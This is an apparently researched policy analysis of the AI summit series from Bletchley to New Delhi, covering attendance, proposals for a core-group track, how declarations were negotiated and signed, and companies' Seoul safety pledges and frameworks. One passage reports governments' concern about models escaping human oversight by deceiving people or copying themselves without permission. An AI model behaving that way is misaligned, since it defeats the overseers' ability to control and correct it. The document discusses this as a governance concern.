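These accounts come from people who wanted Paris to continue what Bletchley had started, and Ó hÉigeartaigh admits that he had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing. But the two RUSI articles agree that the official programme gave very little room to the safety work from Bletchley and Seoul. A French official might reply that the report was already public and that four other themes needed time on the programme.

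The wider summit did not satisfy civil society either. After Seoul, campaigners had complained that narrow corporate interests dominated AI safety and called for mandatory commitments and more say for workers and the public. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* found that many of these concerns remained in some form after Paris, despite the broader agenda. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that France included outside groups in its steering committee and working groups, but that their impact varied and few of their members could get into the main summit. Giving workers a theme of their own at the summit did not necessarily give them influence over the result.

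### How large the crowds were

Attendance figures for the summits count different things.

| Summit | Governments | Delegates | Delegates and exhibition visitors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 and the EU | about 150 | no exhibition |
| Seoul, 2024 | about 30 | – | – |
| Paris, 2025 | about 100 | over 1,000 | – |
| New Delhi, 2026 | over 90 signed the declaration | – | 250,000 expected; 600,000 reported |

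The Paris summit had about seven times as many delegates as Bletchley. The working groups that prepared it had five times as many members as Bletchley had guests.

Attendance at New Delhi is much harder to compare, because both figures include visitors to the exhibition. The lower one is an estimate that Indian officials gave during the week of the summit, according to Chatham House, and the higher one is from Brookings. One clue to the size of the expert gathering is a side event on AI governance that Hickok and colleagues helped to run. It drew over 400 people, more than twice the whole attendance at Bletchley.

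Attendance at the summits has grown far faster than the number of people who take part in decisions, which matters more. In New Delhi, heads of state and company chiefs went to closed-door events, much as they had at Bletchley.

### A core group and a wider circle

Lucia Velasco, an AI policy researcher, gives a practical argument for a narrow subject in *The AI Summit Series*, which GovAI published before the Paris summit. Ministers and chief executives are already invited to the G7, the G20, the World Economic Forum, UNESCO's meeting on AI ethics, the UN's AI for Good summit and others. They cannot go to everything, so they will send a deputy to any event that does not offer something distinct. Those who attend can think hard about one or two topics but not five. Later hosts also inherit the promises made on every topic and find it difficult to keep track of them all. The paper recommends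 concentrating on advanced AI, which no other major forum does, and tying the agenda to the work of the AI safety institutes.

Velasco and colleagues developed this idea into a two-track plan. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI and consist of a core group of governments, with the leading AI companies as members or observers. To qualify, a government would need strong AI capabilities, authority over companies building advanced AI, a concentration of experts or a working system of regulation. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and cover uses of AI in the public interest. The host would set the agenda for Track 2, while the Track 1 governments would set their own. Political declarations would come mainly from Track 1.

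The two-track arrangement is meant to combine a stable core with the host's freedom to invite guests. It was chosen over three simpler options. If the host invites whomever it likes, it keeps control and can move quickly, but the group changes every year and some governments will suspect favouritism. If published criteria fix the membership, the same people can build on their earlier work, but a few powerful states may dominate. If every country can come, nobody can complain of exclusion, but the group is likely to water down whatever it agrees.

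This plan has fewer supporters than it seems to. Velasco was the lead author of the Oxford memo and the only author of the GovAI essay, and four of the five authors of Dennis and colleagues' article also worked on the memo. Two of the memo's authors work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would get a place in Track 1 while most governments would not. According to the memo, not every author agrees with every recommendation.

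Bletchley is good evidence for the plan in one respect. On the first day, about thirty governments agreed that frontier AI was risky, and on the second, a group of eleven agreed with the companies that it should be tested. Velasco and colleagues describe the British summit as already having two parts. But those eleven were the United States, its allies and partners, and the EU. The memo's possible list for Track 1 adds China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates, for a total of sixteen. Agreement would matter more with China in the group but would be harder to reach, and the second day at Bletchley shows only what such a group could do without China.

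At the Paris summit, safety had a place on paper, under the theme of trust, but discussion of it still ended up in hotels. A separate track protects a subject only if someone other than the host can insist on it. To allow this, Velasco and colleagues propose giving Track 1 governments control of their own agenda, but they also leave the host with final authority over what its summit delivers. A host in Macron's position could accept both tracks and still give one of them most of the attention. In a July 2026 update, after New Delhi, Velasco and colleagues renewed the case for two tracks and noted that hosts were still setting the agenda.

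Ó hÉigeartaigh would go further and keep the subjects separate. He expects that a summit covering extreme risks, faster adoption, inclusion and present harms would set the communities behind each subject against one another and produce weak results on all of them. He also thinks the US government would more easily accept a narrow focus on the security of the most advanced models, because it would not involve regulation across the whole of society. That is plausible, but the Paris summit gives some reason for doubt. Vance objected to talking about safety as such, and he might not have attended a summit in February 2025 that was only about safety.

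Nuclear history offers some support for a wider subject. Campos and Touzet, who prefer two tracks or a new forum on risk, point to the 1955 Geneva conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, which was separate from the leaders' summit there that year. Governments sent technical experts to share knowledge about civilian nuclear power, which drew attention to nuclear safety and helped to create an international forum during the Cold War. The benefits brought rivals together, and discussion of the risks followed. France could say that benefits also brought rivals to its own summit in Paris, but discussion of the risks did not follow there.

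### Small meetings first

Chatham House is sceptical of large summits, whatever tracks they have. It thinks the New Delhi summit was too crowded and had too many agendas to make real progress on international governance. It recommends developing solutions in smaller expert or regional meetings first, then using large summits to spread the ones that work. Its examples include scientists writing joint reports, civil society groups trying to agree on "red lines" such as the use of AI for bioterrorism, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's conference, which has no national prestige at stake and attracts researchers from China. Countries good at building consensus, such as Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland, could then champion the results.

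Scientific bodies are attractive because experts can disagree about a technical question without embarrassing a government. A Chinese and an American scientist can also sit on the same panel when their ministers would not appear together. Chatham House expects such bodies to build trust across political divides in this way.

The *International AI Safety Report* is close to what Chatham House has in mind. Governments at Bletchley supported it and 100 scientists worked on it. The small meeting worked, but the report did not reach the wider political audience it should have reached at the large Paris gathering. A good expert text still needs a minister who wants to use it, and the host decides how many ministers hear about it. This is a weakness in the second half of the proposal, since Chatham House explains how to find solutions better than why governments would adopt them.

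Small groups can also repeat the inequalities of large ones, as Chatham House itself warns. A meeting of thirty specialists will draw heavily on the universities and companies that employ specialists, most of which are in a few countries.

### Who is left out

Governments and campaigners outside the core group fear that a few rich countries will set the rules for everyone else. This was the main point of the Chinese delegation's appeal at Bletchley. China itself had one of the strongest claims to a seat in any talks on AI, but that does not weaken the argument. Other participants there noted that developing countries will feel the effects of AI even if they lack the technology to build it. Hickok and colleagues, who work on digital rights, use the term "Global Majority" for the more than 80% of the world's population who live outside the rich countries. They welcome New Delhi's emphasis on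 access to AI but fear that it will fade when the summits return to Europe.

Whom to invite depends partly on what the summit is trying to agree. A government whose companies train no frontier models cannot cheat on an agreement to hold such models back, so the agreement could work without it. But that government would suffer if the agreement failed, which gives it a strong claim to know what the others have agreed and whether they are keeping to it. Its claim to a veto is less clear. The case for inviting more countries is stronger for common standards, because each country that stays outside may set its own tests, which companies would also have to meet. If the subject is access to AI, countries that already have it are poorly placed to say what the others need.

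The second day at Bletchley fits this objection fairly well. The eleven planned to share their test results with other countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so safely and appropriately. Kenya and Brazil attended the first day but had no part in deciding what "appropriately" meant. The statement bound no government, so the harm was small. The objection would be more serious if the group became permanent.

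Under the Oxford plan, the Track 1 governments would choose the hosts, and only they could bid to host. A steering committee of the same governments could propose guests for Track 2. The memo's suggested list of Track 1 countries includes none from Africa or Latin America. It also omits Switzerland, so under that list the Swiss could not have bid for the 2027 summit. Velasco and colleagues want to review the criteria periodically, but a core group that controls its own criteria has little incentive to let others in.

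The opposite approach has not given outsiders much power so far. In New Delhi, the Indian government accredited civil society events and put some of them on the main programme, which was more than Britain had done. But it did not admit civil society on the day Modi spoke to heads of state and company executives. Hickok and colleagues found little connection between what academics and campaigners discussed and what governments decided. They call for sessions in which officials, companies and civil society deliberate together, instead of panels that decide nothing. Bletchley's roundtables had faults, but they came closer to this than the larger summits did, because with 150 people in the building a campaigner could end up at a table with a minister.

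A combination that neither side proposes might therefore be worth trying. A small core group would negotiate agreements about restraint, include a few countries that have no frontier AI industry, and publish an account of what it agreed. Adding three or four such countries would probably slow the discussion only a little.

### Signs of a bad choice

A host can often tell in advance that its combination of guests and subject is going wrong. One sign is that nobody with the power to make decisions is coming. Some governments send a head of state to the AI summits and others a junior official, and those that send a leader may reasonably wonder why the rest did not. Velasco and colleagues contrast this with the G20 and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, where heads of government know that the others expect them in person. Rank is only a rough guide, though. A digital minister with authority over AI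 policy at home may be able to commit a government to more than a president who comes only to give a speech. It is therefore useful for a host to ask each government what its delegate will be allowed to agree to.

A guest with the authority to make decisions can use it to oppose the host. Vance had far more authority in Paris than Wu had at Bletchley, and he used it to reject much of what the earlier summits had stood for. That was a bad result for the host, but it showed the position of the United States, home to the leading AI companies, which a summit of agreeable deputies would have hidden.

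The other sign is that the subject is so wide that no official is responsible for a result. Bletchley did assign its main products. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was to lead the scientific report, and the new British safety institute was to build up testing. But the chair's summary left bolder ideas, such as the "gates" before release, to later summits without putting anyone in charge of them. The safety frameworks had a similar problem in Paris. The companies had promised them in Seoul, to a different host, and the French programme had five themes but no session at which anyone had to ask whether the companies had kept their promise.

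Geneva faces the same risk. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications plans to bring together governments, international organisations, academia, companies and civil society, and to give equal attention to AI's opportunities and to its safe and trustworthy use. Almost any topic in AI fits under one of those two headings. Whether the summit produces a result that someone is responsible for will depend on whether Fabiola Gianotti, the Swiss delegate, can get a named person to take charge of each item before June.

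## Negotiating a declaration that rivals will sign

The host of an AI summit usually has a couple of months to find a text that is worth announcing but that governments will still sign. Almost no government would sign a text that required a licence for every AI model, for example. Rivals make this harder, because one may want a phrase that the other cannot accept.

### From the first draft to the last signature

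The host writes the first draft and sends it to the sherpas, who consult ministries at home and reply with comments. Most of this happens in private. The EU's part is easier to follow because the European Commission needs the member states' permission to negotiate even a non-binding text, and the documents from that process survive.

The Commission notified the member states of its plans for the Paris summit on 19 November 2024, and they authorised it to negotiate on 2 December. Their officials discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January. The Commission submitted the final version on 4 February, six days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The schedule for New Delhi was tighter: the procedure began on 15 January 2026 with the Council's *Commission’s intention to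 enter into discussions* (2026), and the member states had a text ready for endorsement by 13 February. An EU government with a serious objection therefore had about four weeks to raise it.

A red line is a phrase or omission that would make a government refuse to sign. Governments rarely publish their red lines, so the host learns them from the comments. To get around them, it can add words that let each government decide how far a sentence applies to it. The Bletchley Declaration uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, and in it the governments accepted that their approaches might differ "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The United States and China could each read this wording as permission to carry on as before.

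The host can also narrow the declaration's scope or rename a proposal. A footnote to the Paris statement limits it to civil uses of AI, which keeps defence ministries out of the negotiation. India's proposed "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools and guidance, became the "Trusted AI Commons" during the negotiations, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026).

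As a last resort, the host can drop the disputed sentence. In the Paris text that EU delegations received on 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), participants work towards "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the French presidency's published version, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), they only "take notes of" discussions in other forums. A leaked draft of 30 January already had the weaker wording, so either France added the mapping and then removed it, or the EU was approving a slightly outdated text. Otherwise the wording barely changed in the twelve days between the leaked draft and the published statement, which both have "though" in place of "through".

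By the time the leaders arrive, the host is mostly collecting signatures. Some governments are waiting for approval from home and others want to see who else has signed, so hosts keep the list open. In Paris, the Élysée told reporters that more countries might sign in the hours after the summit. Three countries joined the New Delhi declaration after the event, as New Zealand had done with the Bletchley declaration. Late signatories have no say in the wording, but signing gives them a place in the summit series and adds to the host's list, with very little effort on either side.

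### Breadth against depth

A declaration's breadth is the number of governments that sign it, and its depth is how much they commit to by signing. The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal, who studied fisheries management in the north-east Atlantic, described the tension between the two in 1980 as the law of the least ambitious program. If an agreement needs the consent of every significant party, and each party judges it only on its merits, the group can do no more than its least enthusiastic member will accept.

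Suppose five governments rate how demanding a text is on a scale from 0 to 10, and the highest ratings they will accept are 2, 5, 6, 8 and 9. All five will sign only if the text rates 2 or lower. If the host gives up on the most reluctant government, the other four will sign a text rated 5. Three will sign at 6, two at 8 and one at 9. A crude measure of what each text achieves is its rating multiplied by the number of governments that sign it. That gives 10 for five governments, 20 for four, 18 for three, 16 for two and 9 for one, so by this measure the host does best to leave out the most reluctant government.

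The thin text can score higher if the reluctant government matters more than the others. If it counts as six governments, because many of the leading AI companies are there, the text that everyone signs scores (6 + 4) × 2 = 20, the same as the deeper text without it. If it counts as more than six, the thin text scores higher. A host that mainly wants to influence the companies building frontier AI therefore has good reason to accept a thin text to keep the United States and China, while a host that wants common rules for AI in hospitals has much less reason to.

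A host can escape Underdal's rule by removing either of its two conditions. It can stop requiring everyone's consent and offer a deeper text to a smaller group, as Britain did on the second day at Bletchley. Or it can give a reluctant government another reason to sign, such as a trade deal or a prominent place on the stage, so that the government no longer judges the text on its merits alone. In Paris, France used a variation on the smaller group. All the signatories endorsed a statement about the new platform for public interest AI, but a footnote names only nine countries as the platform's founding members: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia.

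The summits so far have produced five main texts.

| Text | Countries that signed | Risks named | Task with a date or measure | Other bodies named | United States, China and Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28, plus the EU | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation | None, except to meet again in 2024 | None by name, only "existing international fora" | All three signed |
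| Seoul, leaders, 2024 | 10, plus the EU | None specifically | None | UN, G7, G20, OECD, Council of Europe, Global Partnership on AI | United States and Britain signed |
| Seoul, ministers, 2024 | 27, plus the EU | Help with chemical and biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight | Proposals on severe risks before the Paris summit | AI safety institutes; weapons conventions | United States and Britain signed |
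| Paris, 2025 | 57, plus international organisations and others | Risks to "information integrity" | None | UN, UNESCO, African Union, OECD, Council of Europe, EU, G7, G20 | China signed |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90, plus the EU and a UN fund | None | None | None by name | All three signed |

The ministers in Seoul went into the most detail. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave non-state actors meaningful help in making or using chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model that could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit. The wording is cautious, but this is the only passage in the five texts where governments gave themselves a deadline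 for anything beyond a meeting or a report.

Support for the text extended beyond rich allies, with India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia endorsing it along with the United States and Britain. But China, which had signed at Bletchley six months earlier, is on neither Seoul list.

The number of countries signing rose from 27 at Seoul to 57 at Paris and 90 at New Delhi, while the content got thinner. This fits Underdal's rule but is weak evidence for it, because the hosts also changed the subject and invited many more governments. The Paris statement does not fit the rule neatly. It contained no deadline and mentioned risk only once, so its lack of ambition should have made it easy to sign, but the United States and Britain refused. A single scale from 0 to 10 does not capture cases where a government finds a text harmless but objects to its vocabulary.

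### The refusal in Paris

EU officials were already discussing a draft of the French statement on 14 January 2025, six days before Donald Trump returned to the White House. Transformer's *Leaked* published a later version, dated 30 January, in the week before the summit. It still mentioned diversity, inclusion, gender equality and sustainability, which the new US administration was removing from its own policies. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that signing would probably not be in the administration's interest, and that if the United States declined, Britain should strongly consider declining too. Reuters had also seen the draft, but its reporters could not tell whether the United States would accept it, according to Business Recorder.

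People who wanted a stronger text were just as unhappy. France had dropped the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had promised to work on. Bradley said the draft contained "effectively nothing except for platitudes", and Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called it a wasted opportunity. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, was more positive. He thought the observatory on AI's energy use was an important step and the public interest platform was promising, though he also wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks.

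The changes the United States asked France to make are known only from press reports. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh's article for RUSI, The Times reported on the first day of the summit that Washington did not want the statement to mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. Another Times report, reposted by Storyfa, adds that the Americans pushed to remove the language about inclusive and sustainable AI. An official who negotiated for one of the signatories told the Financial Times that the references to multilateralism had put the United States off, in a report reproduced in Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. The US government gave no official reasons, according to the Law Gazette.

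France changed almost nothing in response. The draft of 30 January already left out existential risk, so there was nothing on that subject to remove. The final statement kept the energy observatory, the aim of "making AI sustainable for people and the planet", and references to UN resolutions and the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology. French officials may have thought that other signatories valued these passages too much for France to cut them. Rewriting the statement during the summit would also have been hard, because the EU had its final version by 4 February and changes would probably have meant going back to 27 governments for approval.

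In his speech on 11 February, Vance dismissed talk of AI safety and warned against working with "authoritarian" regimes, saying that it "never pays off in the long term". Zhang Guoqing, China's vice-premier, was sitting a few yards away. Confirmation that the United States and Britain would not sign the declaration came soon afterwards, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, a reprint from the Guardian.

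China's signature surprised some observers, DW (2025) reported, perhaps because the statement promises AI that is transparent and based on human rights. But the promise carries no obligation, and France had qualified it with the phrase "taking into account international frameworks for all". The statement also gave China things it had asked for at Bletchley, such as help for developing countries, and it supported talks at the UN, where China has a seat and the G7 is not in charge. The American refusal made signing more attractive, because it let China look like the more cooperative power. The passages that seem to have led the US to refuse were probably among those that appealed to Beijing.

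Britain's refusal is harder to explain. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that the government said it agreed with much of the declaration but felt that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal with the harder questions about national security. Someone close to the government gave the Financial Times nearly the opposite reason, that the wording was "too restrictive". The prime minister's spokesperson denied that Britain was following the United States and claimed not to know the American position. Britain signed separate agreements on sustainable AI and cybersecurity at the summit, so it was not boycotting the event.

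Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, said it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade association, welcomed the refusal to sign because it kept open opportunities to work with American partners. In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, scholars attributed the refusal partly to alignment with the United States. They regretted it for a different reason from the safety campaigners, as they welcomed the Paris text's move away from a preoccupation with existential threats.

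The British complaint about the Paris statement was accurate, since the text has nothing on national security. But a year later Britain signed the New Delhi declaration, which contains even less about global governance and only notes that a deeper understanding of AI's "potential security aspects" remains important. If vagueness had been the real obstacle, Britain should have refused again. This time, however, the United States was signing too. The simplest explanation for the earlier refusal is that in February 2025, with Trump imposing tariffs on British steel, the government did not want to sign a statement that the White House had rejected.

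The press reported 60 or 61 signatories in Paris. The list the Élysée published on the day has 57 states, with Estonia entered twice, and 15 other names, including the UN and the AI company Hugging Face. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye endorsed the Bletchley text but are missing from the Paris list, though some may have been slow to decide or had nobody there with the authority to sign.

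### New Delhi and the ninety countries

India had co-chaired the Paris summit and so had seen the refusal at close quarters. Its own declaration opens with a Sanskrit motto, "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and has seven pillars, which the Indian organisers called chakras. Under each pillar the governments took note of, or recognised, something voluntary. The official text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), covers the following:

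- **Democratising AI resources:** a charter on giving more countries access to the basic resources for building and using AI.
- **Economic growth and social good:** the Global AI Impact Commons, which is meant to help countries copy uses of AI that have worked elsewhere.
- **Secure and trusted AI:** the Trusted AI Commons, which collects technical tools, benchmarks and good practice.
- **Science:** a network of institutions that use AI in research.
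- **Access for social empowerment:** a platform for exchanging knowledge about AI that widens access to services and opportunities.
- **Human capital:** principles for retraining workers and a playbook on developing the workforce.
- **Resilience, innovation and efficiency:** principles for energy-efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure.

Several of these could help a ministry that is starting from nothing, but the declaration sets no budget, target or deadline for any of them. According to DGA Group, the EU endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld its support from some of the initiatives because it thought they duplicated the UN's work.

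The organisers had planned to release the declaration on Friday 20 February, but that day Ashwini Vaishnaw, the technology minister, postponed it to Saturday. "We are just trying to maximise the number," he said, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). He had more than 70 signatories and hoped for over 80. He compared his total with the 60 or so in Paris but declined to name any country that had signed or was still deciding, as Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (2026) reported. The text was still unpublished on Saturday afternoon.

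Vaishnaw was probably telling the truth about the delay, although delays of this kind often mean that negotiators are quarrelling over a sentence. The Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) shows that EU officials had the wording for endorsement a week earlier, and it is the same as in the draft of 10 February. The European Commission had already quoted the declaration's opening in a press release on the Friday. India extended the summit by a day to get more signatories.

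The number of endorsements kept growing, and news organisations counted them differently. On Saturday evening, Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations. The same evening, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the state broadcaster's News On AIR, combined them into a total of 88. By Tuesday, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, and Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) put the total at 91, although its headline counts the two organisations as nations.

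The 92 entries on the official list are 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor areas. Since 86 countries plus three makes 89, either one more country joined or an earlier count was wrong.

The New Delhi declaration is more impressive for who signed it than for how many did. The signatories include the United States, China and Britain, both Russia and Ukraine, and both Iran and Israel. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing. Some countries that had signed in Paris, including South Africa and Thailand, did not sign in New Delhi.

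The United States made clear that it thought it was agreeing to very little. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He said this hours before the close, according to Intelligibberish's *75 Nations Sign the Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). The American delegation instead encouraged other governments to build their own "sovereign" AI with American chips, cloud services and models, according to Brookings. Nolan reports that India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on technology supply chains, at the same summit.

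### A diplomatic victory or an empty text

MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) calls the result a "diplomatic victory" for India, which got the United States to sign alongside China a year after it had declined to sign a similar text in France. Britain, which had also declined, signed too. India does business with both the United States and China and belongs to clubs with each of them, so neither had to worry that signing would look like a concession to the other. On this reading, trust in India as host secured signatures that France had failed to get through persistence.

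Alternatively, the governments may have signed because the declaration required nothing of them. Critics found it too generic to protect the public, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026), and it contains no concrete commitment to regulate AI.

One way to choose between the two is to ask who made concessions. The declaration that the United States signed a year after Paris omits or qualifies most of what the press said it had objected to there. It does not mention the UN or any kind of risk, existential or otherwise. The words "inclusive", "inclusivity" and "sustainable" do not appear, although DGA Group calls inclusivity a central theme of Modi's speech. The only environmental content is a short section on energy and natural resources, mostly about making AI systems efficient. The declaration still refers to international cooperation, but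 adds a phrase about "respecting national sovereignty".

India, as host, therefore made almost all the concessions. DGA Group likewise thinks India softened some provisions under outside pressure. No one has reported any concession by Kratsios, who could repeat his government's position from the podium while his colleagues prepared to sign.

China's signature is also weak evidence of trust. China barely took part in the New Delhi summit because it fell during the Chinese New Year, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). A government that endorses a declaration after barely attending the summit probably thinks the text doesn't matter much. India's good relations may have helped it win some of the ninety signatures, but a declaration with so little substance hardly tests those relations.

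The best defence of India is that no host could have got more. If the United States is the least enthusiastic party and its consent is essential, Underdal's rule implies that only a weak text is possible. The alternative was a second public split in two years, after which the US government might have stopped coming. A host that mainly wants to keep Washington and Beijing in the same series can reasonably prefer ninety signatures on a bland text to sixty on a more strongly worded one that changes just as little.

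But this defence applies only to the declaration, and India could have offered a second text to countries willing to go further, as Britain had at Bletchley. Of the 27 countries whose ministers planned in Seoul to define thresholds for severe risks, 25 signed in New Delhi. The US government had since changed its mind, and a few others might have followed it, but most still had the same reasons to want the thresholds as in May 2024. They could have put that work in an annex without American permission.

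## Obtaining pledges from companies

Only a handful of companies can build the models covered by the thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul. A government can bind such a company by law, but this takes years, and most governments at an AI summit have no frontier developer to legislate for. Hosts therefore also ask companies for pledges. A chief executive can sign a pledge without a vote in parliament, and can do so even if the company's government has not endorsed the summit's texts. China endorsed neither of the Seoul texts, but the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the companies' pledge.

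### Getting rivals to sign

Most of the persuasion happens in private, as in Sunak's talks with three company heads in Downing Street before he announced the Bletchley summit. Companies can hope for something in return, such as a say in rules they expect anyway or an argument that no law is needed.

A summit gives its host a public occasion for competitors to sign pledges on the same day. A developer that promises on its own to withhold a dangerous model risks losing business to one that doesn't, so each is more willing to sign if its rivals do. The White House took a similar approach in 2023, when seven companies made voluntary commitments on AI in July and eight more followed in September. Apple joined in July 2024.

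Hosts can get signatures more easily than results. At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Politico reported in late April 2024, almost six months later, that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI safety institute that access. In Seoul, the hosts asked companies to publish a document by the next summit, a commitment any outsider could check.

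### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

At the Seoul summit, South Korea and Britain added innovation and inclusion to safety, the subject of the Bletchley summit. They announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day, 21 May 2024, so the companies must have settled the wording before the leaders met.

Sixteen companies and laboratories signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), promising to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Zhipu AI.

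- **I. Assessment.** Companies assess the risks of a frontier model before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They consider results from outside evaluators and their home governments, also as appropriate.
- **II. Thresholds.** They set the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. They explain how they chose each threshold, give examples, and monitor how close a model is to crossing one.
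- **III. Mitigation.** They describe how they will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or by guarding its unreleased weights. (The weights are the numbers that a model has learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.)
- **IV. Crossing a threshold.** They set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and continue only if the remaining risk would stay below it. In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
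- **V. Improvement.** They keep investing in their ability to do all of this.
- **VI. Accountability.** They keep to paragraphs I to V and assign people and money to the work.
- **VII. Publicity.** They report publicly on what they have done, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They share further details with trusted parties, including their home governments, as appropriate.
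- **VIII. Outsiders.** They explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in assessing their models and frameworks.

Paragraph IV contains the boldest promise in any summit text, because a company that keeps it may have to abandon a product it has paid to develop. But the company sets the threshold and decides whether a model has reached it. Thresholds set by ministers would have given outsiders something to compare the companies' thresholds with, but France dropped the subject.

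The hosts also got very little access to information about the companies. Companies share confidential details with their home governments, which means Beijing for Zhipu and Washington for most of the others. Britain and South Korea could learn only what most signatories chose to publish or share.

The companies reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they publicly explained what they changed and why. Yoshua Bengio, who was leading the scientific report that Britain had commissioned, welcomed the pledge but thought it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Tech Monitor.

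### Who published a framework

Ten of the 16 companies had published a framework by about the time of the Paris summit in February 2025, according to METR's tracker, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR is a research organisation that had proposed policies of this kind in 2023. xAI's framework was only a draft, dated 10 February, the day the summit opened.

Four more companies joined the pledge after the Seoul summit: Magic and Nvidia from the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added some of these names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

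| Position | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories with a framework around the Paris deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | 10 |
| Later signatory with a framework around the Paris deadline | Magic | 1 |
| Published later in 2025 | Nvidia | 1 |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| Published none | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 6 |

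IBM summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty signatories as having broken their promise, including IBM, Samsung and all three Chinese signatories.

The deadline seems to have worked on willing companies. METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered three. The tracker listed eleven around the Paris summit, several of them published in the days before it opened. According to an update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced over half of the frameworks in 2025. Progress almost stopped after the deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve in December 2025, and Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, still counted twelve in September 2026. Neither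 the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration set a new deadline for the companies that had missed it.

The eight companies that have not published could argue that the pledge does not apply to them, because it covers only frontier AI and none of them builds the strongest models. Naver, G42 and Cohere could have made the same argument, but they published anyway.

Mistral has a different objection to assessments of this kind. It releases its models' weights, so its customers decide how to adapt them and can build in the safety controls they need. It told Axios that open models that outsiders can examine are a check on "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". This is a fair point about the concentration of power, but it doesn't address the promise Mistral made in Seoul. A developer cannot recall weights after releasing them, which is a reason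 to set thresholds beforehand. Meta was also releasing open models when it signed, and it published a framework.

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, had signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a much stronger measure, a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

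### What the frameworks commit companies to

Even the published frameworks leave out parts of the Seoul text. METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of the twelve, all except those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. Eight set conditions for halting the development of a model, and nine for halting its release. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI set no conditions for halting development, although all four had agreed to paragraph IV.

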